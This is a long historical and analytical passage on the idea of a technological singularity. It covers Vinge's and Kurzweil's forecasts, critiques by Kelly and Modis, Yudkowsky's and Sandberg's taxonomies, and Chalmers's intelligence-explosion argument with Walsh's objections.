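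On 16 September, two days before Hanson and Yudkowsky debated that argument, Vinge had posted his own ranking of the possible outcomes. He thought the most likely was a very sudden takeoff that started in systems spread across many small processors. The second most likely was no singularity at all, because programmers would fail to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification and a gentle merging of society and its machines tied for third. Finney and colleagues include Hanson's response, which begins "O.K. Uncle." Hanson had assumed that Vinge had a specific concept in mind, but Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and to hold his views on the date and speed as separate opinions.

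This was a fair reading of the two statements. On that definition, a change would count as the singularity whether it took a century or an afternoon. Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, argued that in some respects the singularity had already happened, because companies build things, such as the Boeing 747, that no single person fully understands. Yudkowsky wrote a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which the Singularity appears to people of various professions and each sees it in terms of their own work.

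On 19 September Vinge agreed that someone who became more than human would regard the event as a horizon. He still preferred "singularity", partly because "horizon" suggests that the traveller remains the same person. He compared the change to an embryo growing into a child. The child includes everything the embryo was, but he thought it misleading to say that the embryo moves on to better things.

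### Vinge on a future without the singularity

Vinge returned to the possibility of failure in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), a talk for the Long Now Foundation, which encourages people to think in terms of thousands of years. He described a possible scenario in which progress stalls. Programmers never learn to make good use of increasingly powerful hardware, and the largest software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop wanting faster chips, so manufacturers slow down. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, ends without reaching any physical limit. Vinge called this the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined elderly nerds in 2040 asking where the singularity was.

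In 1998 he had suggested a half-serious law for such a world, in which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. If the hardware doubled every two years, the software would improve by the same amount every two years, and there would be no runaway improvement. He had also said he would consider the singularity likely if engineers stopped specifying large systems step by step and turned to methods more like those of biology. Modern neural networks fit this description fairly well, since engineers train them on data instead of writing out their behaviour. Demand for advanced chips has also grown. So far, then, events look little like the Age of Failed Dreams.

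Vinge described three long-term futures without a singularity. One was a return to the Cold War's nuclear standoff, which might end in war. Another was a golden age, with a smaller population and a high standard of living for everyone. The third was a cycle in which civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers, which he found much more plausible than the golden age. As insurance, he wanted self-sufficient settlements away from the Earth, and he urged people to reject any major human spaceflight programme that did not aim to cut launch costs at least tenfold.

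Vinge still thought that the singularity was the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe. He discussed long-term plans only for a world without a singularity because, in his view, a singularity made long-term thinking impractical "almost by definition". But if people can foresee even a little of what superhuman minds would do, long-term planning is worthwhile with or without a singularity.

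## Ray Kurzweil and the singularity movement, 1996 to 2012

Vinge thought people could neither foresee nor easily prevent the singularity. Some of his readers decided to bring it about, and in the late 1990s they built a small movement around the word. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil introduced the word to a much larger public and dated the singularity to 2045.

### The movement and its organisations

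The Extropians, whose email list had hosted the 1998 debate, named themselves after "extropy", their word for the opposite of entropy (disorder). In 1991 one of them, who wrote as Mark Plus, coined "Singularitarian" for someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. The word later came to mean an activist who tries to make the singularity happen.

Yudkowsky was 17 when he put his essay "Staring into the Singularity" online in 1996. It contains the argument about ever shorter doublings that Hanson criticised two years later. In "The Singularitarian Principles" (2000) he presented the singularity as a natural, non-mystical event that was possible, would benefit the world and was worth working towards. That year he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins.

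At first Yudkowsky wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible, because he assumed that a very intelligent machine would also be benevolent. Within about eight months he had begun to doubt this and turned to the question of how to build a machine that would be friendly to people. The movement had formed to speed up the singularity, and it now included an institute that worried about rushing it.

The institute held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University in May 2006 and six more by 2012. In 2009 Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE competitions, opened Singularity University at a NASA research centre in California. It taught entrepreneurs and executives about fast-moving technologies. KQED's *Singularities Surround Us* gives the fees as $25,000 for a nine-week summer programme and $12,000 for three days of executive training, and mentions Google's backing. By then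 people could take a course with "singularity" in its name without holding any view on superhuman minds. The institute sold the Summit to the university at the end of 2012 and soon dropped "singularity" from its own name.

### Kurzweil's version

Kurzweil first became known for machines that read printed text aloud to blind people and for electronic keyboards. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is "irreversibly transformed". He defines a singularitarian as anyone who understands this and has thought about what it means for their own life, a much less demanding definition than Yudkowsky's.

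Kurzweil's argument starts from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In evolution and in technology, each stage supplies the tools for making the next, so progress grows exponentially. As a technology becomes cheaper, people also invest more in it, so the rate of growth itself rises, which Kurzweil calls "double" exponential growth. He estimates that the rate of major technical change doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The total is 20,460 if the rate jumps at the start of each decade, with ten years at twice the rate of 2000, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is about 15,000. Since nobody has a unit for measuring a "year of progress", the figure illustrates his assumption about doubling but cannot be evidence for it.

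Even double exponential growth never reaches infinity, and Kurzweil says that his growth rates stay finite. He says they will "appear to rupture the fabric of human history" only to people who have not enhanced their brains. He quotes Ulam's report of the conversation with von Neumann and takes from it the idea that progress is exponential, although Ulam wrote only that it was accelerating.

Kurzweil's singularity is a different event from Vinge's. Kurzweil's curve is smooth, so he can read a date off it, whereas Vinge expected a sudden change and guessed at a range of years. Kurzweil also finds it "difficult, although not impossible" to see past the singularity. He expects people to become their own successors, rather than be like rabbits beside them, as Vinge suggested. Robots small enough to travel through the brain's capillaries would link neurons to computers, and the machine part of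 each mind would keep growing until it did most of the thinking.

For this reason Kurzweil writes that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological". He expects them to look after anyone who prefers to stay unenhanced, and to seem like devoted servants. But calling the machines human does not settle how they would behave, because humans have not always looked after people with much less power than themselves.

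### The two dates

Kurzweil's first date is 2029, when he expects computers to pass the Turing test by convincing judges in conversation that they are people. He estimated that reproducing what the brain does takes 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a personal computer by about 2020. He also expected brain scans to show how each region works, which would give engineers the software by the mid-2020s.

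The supercomputer came roughly on time, with Japan's K computer passing 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2011, but the personal computer did not. In 2020 a $700 graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 3080, performed about 3 × 10¹³ operations per second in standard arithmetic, so reaching 10¹⁶ would have taken over $200,000 worth of cards. The gap is smaller with lower-precision arithmetic, which is good enough for much of AI.

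The software came from a different source than Kurzweil expected. He predicted a detailed understanding of every brain region within two decades, and neuroscientists are still far from that. The language models of the 2020s came instead from training neural networks on huge amounts of text. This counts against his reasoning more than against his predicted date, though he had allowed for it. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (Kurzweil, 2006), he describes the study of the brain as proof that the software can exist and says that it need not be the only source.

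The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that the brain would be so easy to understand. Kurzweil's book quotes him as musing that our brains may be too weak to understand themselves, as a giraffe's brain is. In a 2007 interview, Hofstadter complained that Kurzweil mixed sound ideas with crazy ones so thoroughly that it was hard to separate them. In 2023, after seeing what language models could do, he said that AI's progress had overturned his expectations and frightened him.

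The second date is 2045. On the website for *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil says that the machines built in that year will have a billion times the power of all the human minds alive when he wrote. The claim concerns everything that the world's factories produce in a year. It does not describe a single machine. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation, which runs roughly as follows:

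1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world then spends about $10¹² a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines perform 10²⁶ calculations per second.
3. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each also come to 10²⁶, so a year's machines match all of humanity.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's machines have a billion times the power of all human brains.

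Computing has to become a billion times cheaper between the first step and the last, which takes 30 doublings of computing power per dollar. For all 30 to happen in about 14 years, there would have to be one every five or six months. The book puts the current pace at about one a year, and at that pace the last step would come in the early 2060s.

Growth is slower still over Kurzweil's longer record. In a talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his statements from 2022 to 2025, he says that a given sum now buys 75 quadrillion times as much computation as it did in 1939. That is about 56 doublings, or one every 18 months, and 30 more at that rate would take until the late 2070s. The date of 2045 therefore depends on the doublings coming faster, which is the "double" in "double exponential". Buying more machines could make up some of the difference, but not a factor of thousands.

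AI Impacts also asks why a multiple of one billion should mark the event. By Kurzweil's figures, new machines match all human brains more than ten years earlier, but he does not count that as the singularity because it would not yet change human intelligence deeply enough. Elsewhere on the website he says that the singularity comes when progress is too fast for unenhanced people to follow. No multiple of computing power measures whether people can follow progress. They might lose track long before 2045, or they might still be able to follow the main results of very fast machines.

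Kurzweil has not changed either date. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, published in June 2024, he repeats the forecast of 2029 that he first made in 1999, and again predicts that people and machines will merge. In an interview with *The Guardian* that month he again gave 2045 for the singularity, but he changed the quantity that is supposed to define it, this time saying that people would expand their intelligence a millionfold.

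### Knees and S-curves

Kurzweil writes that technology is reaching the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable and, soon after, explosive. An exponential curve has no such point. If a quantity doubles every year, a ten-year chart of it seems to turn upward in about the seventh year. On a twenty-year chart, the bend moves to about the seventeenth year and the first ten years look flat. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made this objection in his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. The essay includes drawings by Philip Winston in which a stretch that looks vertical on one chart becomes nearly horizontal when the chart runs ten years further.

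Kurzweil conceded in reply that exponential growth looks the same everywhere, and that the singularity is "not a discrete event". He said he had meant a comparison with the event horizon of a black hole, and that infinity was irrelevant. But he maintained that smooth growth can still have sudden effects. Only a few thousand scientists cared when the Arpanet, the Internet's ancestor, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, but the world changed when the network later grew just as steeply, from 10 million to 80 million.

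This is a good answer, but it makes the knee depend on conditions in the world rather than on the shape of the curve. The later doublings mattered because of the number of people they reached. Kurzweil's book has a similar example, in which lily pads on a lake double every few days. They cover less than 1 percent of the water when the owner leaves on holiday, and all of it seven doublings later. The lake's fixed size makes the last doublings dramatic and also prevents any more.

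The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis bases his case in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) on that second point. He argues that growth in nature follows S-curves, which rise slowly, then fast, then level off at a ceiling. Early on, an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential. When the quantity has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p). At 1 percent of the ceiling, the gap is about 1 percent, too small to detect in ordinary data. At 13 percent, the gap is 15 percent, and at the halfway point the exponential is twice as high.

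Modis takes 15 percent of the ceiling as the point where one can no longer confuse an S-curve with an exponential, and infers that a process at its "knee" has only about a tenfold rise ahead of it. This doesn't follow, because a quantity at a millionth of its ceiling also looks exponential, so one cannot tell from past data whether the ceiling is near or far. To support the inference, Modis adds that nothing below a tenth of its final size can affect society seriously, just as a seedling that small is at the mercy of rabbits. Computers are a counterexample, since they were already changing offices and factories in 1990 and their power has since grown many thousandfold.

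His own forecasts show how hard it is to predict where growth will level off. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow less than eightfold before levelling off. His latest data point was Intel's Poulson processor, which had about 3 billion. Ten years later Nvidia's H100, a different type of chip, had 80 billion, close to a doubling every two years. He also thought that Internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 percent of the population, but more than nine in ten Americans are now online. He fitted two S-curves to world population. The curve for the years since 1900 levels off at no more than 10 billion people, while the curve for the past two thousand years levels off at 1.75 trillion.

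Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve. As Fisher and Severini explain, he thinks that a new technology takes over as the old one levels off, so that successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. Computing had already moved from electromechanical devices to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Modis replies that the successive curves form a larger S-curve, which also levels off, and cites the Italian railways, which grew in three waves and then stopped.

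Neither Kurzweil nor Modis can tell from the curves alone when the larger one will flatten. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional molecular circuits, probably made of carbon nanotubes, to take over by about 2020. The chips that run AI in 2026 are still silicon integrated circuits, so computing has grown past Modis's ceiling without the new technology that Kurzweil expected to sustain it.

### The countdown chart

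The best-known chart in Kurzweil's book, "Countdown to Singularity", plots milestones such as the first cells, agriculture and the personal computer by how long ago they happened and how long the next one took to arrive. Both axes are logarithmic, with each step multiplying the time by ten, and the points fall close to a straight line.

The blogger Kevin Drum, who agreed with most of the book, noticed that the line stopped about 30 years before the present. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended it to the previous month and found that world-changing inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. Kelly went further and argued that such a chart points to "now" whenever someone draws it. Had Benjamin Franklin made one in 1800, it would have announced a singularity in 1800. (Franklin had died in 1790, but the point survives.)

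Modis compiled a list of milestones that can be used to try this. For each of the more recent milestones, the table shows the wait for the next one as a share of the earlier milestone's age, first for an observer in 2000 and then for one in 1800.

| Milestone | Approximate date | Years to the next | Share of its age in 2000 | Share of its age in 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, writing | 2900 BC | 2,470 | 50% | 52% |
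| Democracy | 440 BC | 997 | 41% | 45% |
| Zero and decimals | AD 560 | 901 | 63% | 73% |
| Printing, Renaissance | 1461 | 316 | 59% | 93% |
| Industrial revolution | 1777 | 123 | 55% | – |
| Modern physics, cars | 1900 | 50 | 50% | – |
| DNA, transistor | 1950 | 45 | 90% | – |
| Internet | 1995 | – | – | – |

In both columns the wait is between 41 and 93 percent of the milestone's age. This variation is barely visible on a chart that covers billions of years, so each observer sees a fairly straight line. If the line is extended, the wait shrinks with the age until both reach zero at the observer's own present. On such a line, an event two weeks ago would be followed by another about one week later, which is roughly what Drum found.

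One reason is the method itself. The next milestone on a list must have happened before the observer drew the chart, so the wait between a milestone and the next one can never be longer than the first one's age. The line therefore has to fall as it approaches the present. Kelly's objection to this chart holds, but he overstates it when he says that every exponential behaves this way on such a chart, because an exponential is straight only when the time axis is linear and the other axis is logarithmic.

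The table does show acceleration, since the waits shrink from 2,470 years to 45, but it can't be used to date the singularity. Counting back from 2045 instead of 2000 would change the age of the wheel by less than 1 percent. Kurzweil accepted this in an email that Washington Monthly printed. He wrote that it is not valid to extend a line on such a chart, and that the chart shows only that change sped up in the past. That rules out Drum's extrapolation to weekly inventions, but it also means that the "Countdown to Singularity" chart can't be used to predict a singularity.

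Another suspicion is that Kurzweil chose milestones to suit his argument. He responds in the book with a second chart, which combines fifteen lists from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points scatter more, but the trend is the same. This is a fair reply, because it shows that the pattern does not depend on Kurzweil's own choice of milestones.

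Modis, who had collected the fifteen lists for his own research, says that only twelve were independent. One had reached him without dates, which he added himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Only Sagan's list gave dates for the whole period. In *The Singularity Myth* (2005), Modis had already accused Kurzweil of failing to check data and estimate uncertainties.

Even if the fifteen lists were independent, the people who compiled them all lived at about the same time, and people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. Modis suggests that this alone could produce the pattern, and reports that someone told him he should have included Facebook. A list compiled in 1800 would be a better test than another from the 1990s.

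Modis also tried projecting the milestones forward properly, with the amount of change per milestone growing by a constant factor. The waits between milestones then shrink in a fixed ratio, as in the hyperbolic case, and the formula reaches infinity in about 2022. An S-curve fitted to the same data puts the next milestone in 2033 and the one after in 2078. His later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, notes that the accelerating trend predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 and that none appeared. This is some evidence against the trend, but it depends on his judgement of what counts as a milestone, and someone writing in 2050 might well include the neural networks of the 2010s.

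### The comparison with religion

Kelly was one of many writers to compare Kurzweil's singularity to the Rapture, the moment when, some Christians believe, Jesus will lift the faithful into heaven without their having to die. In both, people who live until a certain moment receive repaired bodies and endless life. The novelist Ken MacLeod called the singularity "the rapture for nerds", and the science journalist John Horgan used the phrase in 2008 to argue that the singularity was a religious vision and a distraction from real problems.

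Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, worked out the comparison in detail in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses divide the world into good and evil. Their writers feel trapped on the evil side and look forward to a new world in which the faithful will have purified bodies. Geraci finds the same pattern in Kurzweil and Moravec, with biology in the place of evil and machines providing the new bodies. The philosopher John Gray, in *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), compares Kurzweil with Victorian spiritualists and early Bolsheviks who hoped that science would defeat death.

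Kurzweil calls the spread of intelligence through the cosmos the "destiny of the universe". Fisher and Severini report that when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered "Not yet". They argue that his law of accelerating returns began as an observation about computer hardware and became a claim about the purpose of the universe. This matters for his forecast because a record of past successions cannot guarantee that each failing technology will find a successor, as a purpose would.

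The usual reply is that a belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. Some physicists distrusted the Big Bang because it sounded like the biblical creation and because a priest, Georges Lemaître, had proposed an early version, but the evidence supported it. Whether machines will surpass people likewise depends on facts about machines, not on the hopes of the people making the forecast.

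The likeness is still a reason to look for wishful thinking. Kurzweil, who hopes to live indefinitely, would be 97 in 2045. Drum, then 46, admitted that it mattered to him whether the singularity was 40 years away. But hope cannot explain the whole movement, since Yudkowsky kept his belief in superhuman AI after he came to fear it.

Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello make a more careful criticism in *Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic* (2012). They argue that people who believe in an intelligence explosion are fideists, meaning that they hold the belief on faith, without proof or adequate evidence. They compare these believers unfavourably with Christian thinkers such as Descartes and Leibniz, who at least tried to prove their case. They accept that the singularity might still happen, so the reply about resemblance does not answer their argument, and only better evidence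 would.

Some of that evidence should arrive soon. In 2002 Kurzweil made a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, though the bet does not cover his prediction of a singularity in 2045. The written rules give each judge two hours with each candidate.

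## Philosophers and researchers separate the meanings, 2007 to 2024

By 2007 a person who expected "the singularity" might mean Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's unforeseeable future or Kurzweil's rising curve of technological progress. Evidence for one often did not support the others. Over the next seventeen years several writers tried to separate the meanings, and philosophers expanded Good's few lines into an argument that critics could attack step by step.

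### Yudkowsky's three schools

In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the debate into accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. He gave each school a fairly modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the recent past suggests | Technology follows smooth curves, so people can date its milestones fairly precisely |
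| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds better than human ones will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything that happens after such minds appear |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Minds that can improve intelligence will use each gain to make further gains | The process runs away at machine speed and soon produces superintelligence |

The core claims support one another. If technology speeds its own progress, it may eventually improve intelligence, and better minds would then speed up technology further and make the future stranger. But Yudkowsky held that the strong claims tend to contradict one another, and gave the example of a forecast that extends Moore's Law to 2099.

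If machines overtake people before 2099, the last part of that forecast describes what minds smarter than the forecaster will build, which the event horizon school holds that nobody can know. The forecast also conflicts with the intelligence explosion, because it depends on chips continuing to improve at the pace set by human engineers. If a new generation of chips takes two years because people need that long to design it, designers who think a thousand times faster might need less than a day.

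Yudkowsky gave no example of the conflict between the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, but predictions about self-improvement provide one. Anyone who says superhuman machines will keep building better machines until they approach the limits of physics is predicting what those machines will do. If their behaviour were completely unpredictable, they might equally well stop after the first improvement.

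He compared the explosion to nuclear fission, in which each split atom can set off others. If each improvement in intelligence leads on average to 0.9 further improvements of similar size, one improvement starts a series of about ten and then the process dies out. If the figure is 1.01, the improvements multiply until something else stops them. The accelerating change school's evidence is that technology in general is speeding up, but this does not show whether the figure is above or below 1.

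The schools work better as categories for claims than for people. Yudkowsky put Vinge in the event horizon school, but Vinge also described machines that design better machines and gave a range of dates.

### Sandberg's nine meanings

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made a longer list in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010). He found nine meanings in the literature, several of them in Vinge's 1993 paper alone. He then collected mathematical models of rapid change and labelled each with the meanings it fitted.

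| Meaning | What happens | Proponents | A model that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | Kurzweil, John Smart | An economy that reinvests its output |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Gary Flake | Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligent systems make themselves more intelligent | Good, Yudkowsky | None with this label |
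| Emergence of superintelligence | Minds far beyond human ones appear | Singularity Institute | Machines that improve steadily and pass a fixed human level |
| Prediction horizon | Nobody can foresee what follows | Vinge | A market with chaotic prices |
| Phase transition | Life or society takes on a new form of organisation | Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen | Separate units that merge under a higher level of control, as cells did in the first animals |
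| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings gains and then a crisis | Sornette, Geoffrey West | Cities that must innovate ever faster to avoid collapse |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down | Modis, the Extropians | An S-curve |
| Infinite progress | Some rate of progress becomes infinite at a finite date | Few, if any | Hyperbolic growth |

Sandberg thought most uses of the word fell into three groups. These are the same as Yudkowsky's schools, and Bostrom had noticed them in 1998. But the models differ more than this grouping suggests. In the superintelligence model, nothing accelerates. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a steady rate from a very low level. The rise seems sudden when it reaches the human range because people barely notice the difference between two very stupid machines.

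A prediction horizon can arise without superhuman minds. Sandberg cites Hamacher's model of an ordinary market in which supply and demand keep adjusting to each other. For some supply and demand curves, the price never settles, and a tiny error in measuring it today grows exponentially until forecasts are useless. D. J. LePoire fitted an S-curve to the progress of physics and put its midpoint in 1925, so if a singularity is an inflexion point, physics has already had one. Yudkowsky had dismissed this meaning because it defines a moment without giving any reason to care about it.

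Sandberg also found a weak point in Kurzweil's mathematics. In Kurzweil's model, growing computing resources make knowledge grow faster, but the resources grow at a fixed exponential rate whatever happens to knowledge. If knowledge also helped to produce resources, as it presumably would in a real economy, the model would give a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil had ruled out growth that fast partly because he thought infinite information very unlikely. Sandberg did not consider this a good reason to reject a model, because Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities but still works well where they don't arise.

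The two kinds of growth can look very similar. Sandberg gives a pair of equations for the growth of knowledge, X, that differ only by a square:

dX/dt = X(1 + ln X), with the solution X = e^(e^t − 1), and

dX/dt = X(1 + (ln X)²), with the solution X = e^(tan t).

Both start at 1. At t = 1 the first has reached 5.6 and the second 4.7. At t = 1.5 the first is at about 33 and the second at 1.3 million. At t = 1.57 the second becomes infinite, while the first remains finite. No one could measure the effect of knowledge on research accurately enough to choose between these equations in advance.

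### Eden's three marks

Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, described the singularity broadly, as an event or phase that will radically change human civilisation. Eden's 2016 report set a stricter test with three marks: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. In a footnote, Eden explained that the group had left superintelligence out of its earlier definition because they took it to be implied.

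Kurzweil clearly meets two of the three conditions. The third, discontinuity, is harder to establish, because his curve is smooth and he told Kelly that the singularity was not a discrete event. Eden allows a discontinuity to last for decades, so Kurzweil meets this condition too, but that makes it difficult to exclude the physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden presents as a critic. Chaisson accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence, but sees it as one more step in cosmic evolution, no more important than earlier ones. Kurzweil also places superintelligence in a series that began with the first cells. The two differ mainly over how much this step matters, which cannot be determined from a growth curve.

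Von Neumann's use of the word lacks one of the three marks, because Ulam's report of it doesn't mention superhuman minds. Sandberg's model of steadily improving machines also lacks one, because it includes superintelligence and a break but no acceleration. The three marks describe a common type of singularity, the one in Vinge's 1993 paper, but they don't cover everything that serious writers have meant by the word.

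Eden's other distinction, between new minds that are machines and new minds that are enhanced people, is more useful in practice. Accounts of the machine version are often dystopian and those of the human version usually utopian, so someone who hears "singularity" may think of either a mortal threat or an end to disease and ageing. Eden blames much of the confusion in the press on mixing the two. Some writers mix them deliberately, however. Eden counts Kurzweil's merged human-machine minds as human, but Kurzweil expects the machine part to do most of the thinking eventually.

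### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, became interested in writing about the singularity after an invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers (2010) notes that people use the word loosely for rapid change with unpredictable results, and strictly for a point where speed and intelligence become infinite. He uses it in a sense between these, to mean Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not either becomes infinite.

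Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long, unless a defeater intervenes.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards, unless a defeater intervenes.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards, unless a defeater intervenes.
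4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long, unless a defeater intervenes.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon afterwards" to mean within decades, so his argument is much more cautious than most forecasts of a singularity. He thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100 but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest could do this. Chalmers kept the definition narrow because, if a defeater were anything that prevented superintelligence, the conclusion would be true by definition. A lack of ability is not a defeater, so anyone who thinks that machines will be unable to improve themselves has to reject one of the premises.

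For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that engineers will eventually be able to simulate it closely. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do the same in less time. He admits that AI has a long history of failed predictions. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so most philosophical objections to AI do not affect the argument, including John Searle's claim that a perfect simulation might understand nothing.

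The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Copying a brain may have the same problem, since a more exact copy would be no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks more promising, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. He expected that the first AI would either come from an extendible method or help people find one.

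The third premise contains Good's argument, and Chalmers makes explicit an assumption that Good left unstated. He calls it the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent.

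These figures depend on a scale for measuring intelligence, and Chalmers concedes that the argument could fail on a different scale. He therefore restates it without relying on general intelligence. If an ability is self-amplifying, he argues, it will grow rapidly, along with any other ability that rises with it. Programming would be self-amplifying if better programmers could build programs that were even better at programming. Scientific reasoning might well rise with programming ability, but wisdom and happiness might not, so rapid growth in programming ability could leave much of what people care about unchanged.

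Chalmers thought a lack of will was the obstacle most likely to stop the process. People might decide against building such machines, or the machines might decide against building their successors. When he discussed this at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent the technology, because a foreign power might then develop it first.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

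Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines become faster but need not become better thinkers. Yudkowsky's 1996 argument about ever shorter doublings describes a speed explosion. Chalmers traces the idea to Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where AI began as a field.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined machines that could do the work of computer scientists. Training the first would be expensive, but copying its memory into others would be cheap. If c is the size of the research community, counting people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys, then

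dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

R is the rate of spending on new machines. Both c and x start at 1. Solomonoff took computing power per dollar to double every four years with a community of the original size, which makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. A community twice as large would halve the doubling time. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

The squared term makes the growth hyperbolic, so c becomes infinite after a time that depends on R. If R is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, this takes between four and five years. It takes about 11 years if R is 0.1 and about 21 if R is 0.01, so cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long.

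Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have broken down. He settled for the more modest claim that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. But even this claim needs the equations to hold almost to the end, because under his formula the community only doubles in the first five and a half years and reaches a hundred times its original size about six weeks before it becomes infinite.

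Chalmers points out that either explosion could happen without the other, but that together they would be more powerful. If each generation in Yudkowsky's argument were also 10 percent more intelligent, both intelligence and speed would become infinite after four years. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule this out, but he sees no reason to think that human brains are near the physical limits on speed or intelligence.

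### The objections of Walsh and Allen

Walsh's main objections concern the steps from AI to AI++. He does not dispute that machines will surpass people. The proportionality thesis fails in his example of a system that gains half as much each time. Chalmers had already called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this type. He replied that a 10 percent gain in ability could lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10 percent, and that even a small gain in intelligence would have large effects if the machines also became much faster.

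Walsh answers the point about speed with an example adapted from Vinge, a dog that could not play chess however fast it thought. This is a good objection to a speed explosion that starts with unintelligent machines, but a weaker one to Chalmers's argument, which starts with machines at the human level. A good mathematician who could do a thousand years of thinking in one year would probably prove some new theorems.

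Walsh also challenges the claim that researchers could soon improve the learning algorithm behind a human-level AI. Walsh argues that progress on such algorithms had been slow and difficult, and that people had made all the improvements to neural networks, with no help from the networks that recognised speech so well in 2016. But at this stage of Chalmers's argument, people are still supposed to make the improvements, and the machine has to take over only in the third premise. The examples are also dated, because today's language models can write programs, unlike speech recognisers.

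Walsh also argues from the theory of computation that faster machines help little with some problems, because the work grows so quickly with the problem's size. If a computer can find the shortest route through 20 cities by trying every order, one a thousand times faster could manage only 22 in the same time. Other problems are undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case, however fast it runs. Walsh admits that AI usually relies on approximate methods and that these limits mostly concern the worst cases. People face the same limits, so a machine could be subject to them and still be far ahead of us.

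Walsh suggests that intelligence may also have a natural limit, and sees little reason to assume that this limit is far above the human level. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the limit. Chalmers probably has the stronger argument, because human evolution was constrained by slow neurons and a skull that had to fit through the birth canal, but these constraints do not show how high the limit is.

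Walsh is right that exponential growth contains no mathematical singularity, but this affects only the strict meaning of the word. Chalmers's version requires machines to become far more intelligent than people, which could happen with or without a mathematical singularity. Kendiukhov later named the two cases the weak singularity, in which machines surpass human intelligence, and the strong singularity, in which their intelligence becomes infinite in finite time. He prefers the strong definition because it leaves no room for argument about whether the event has happened, although he accepts that it cannot literally happen.

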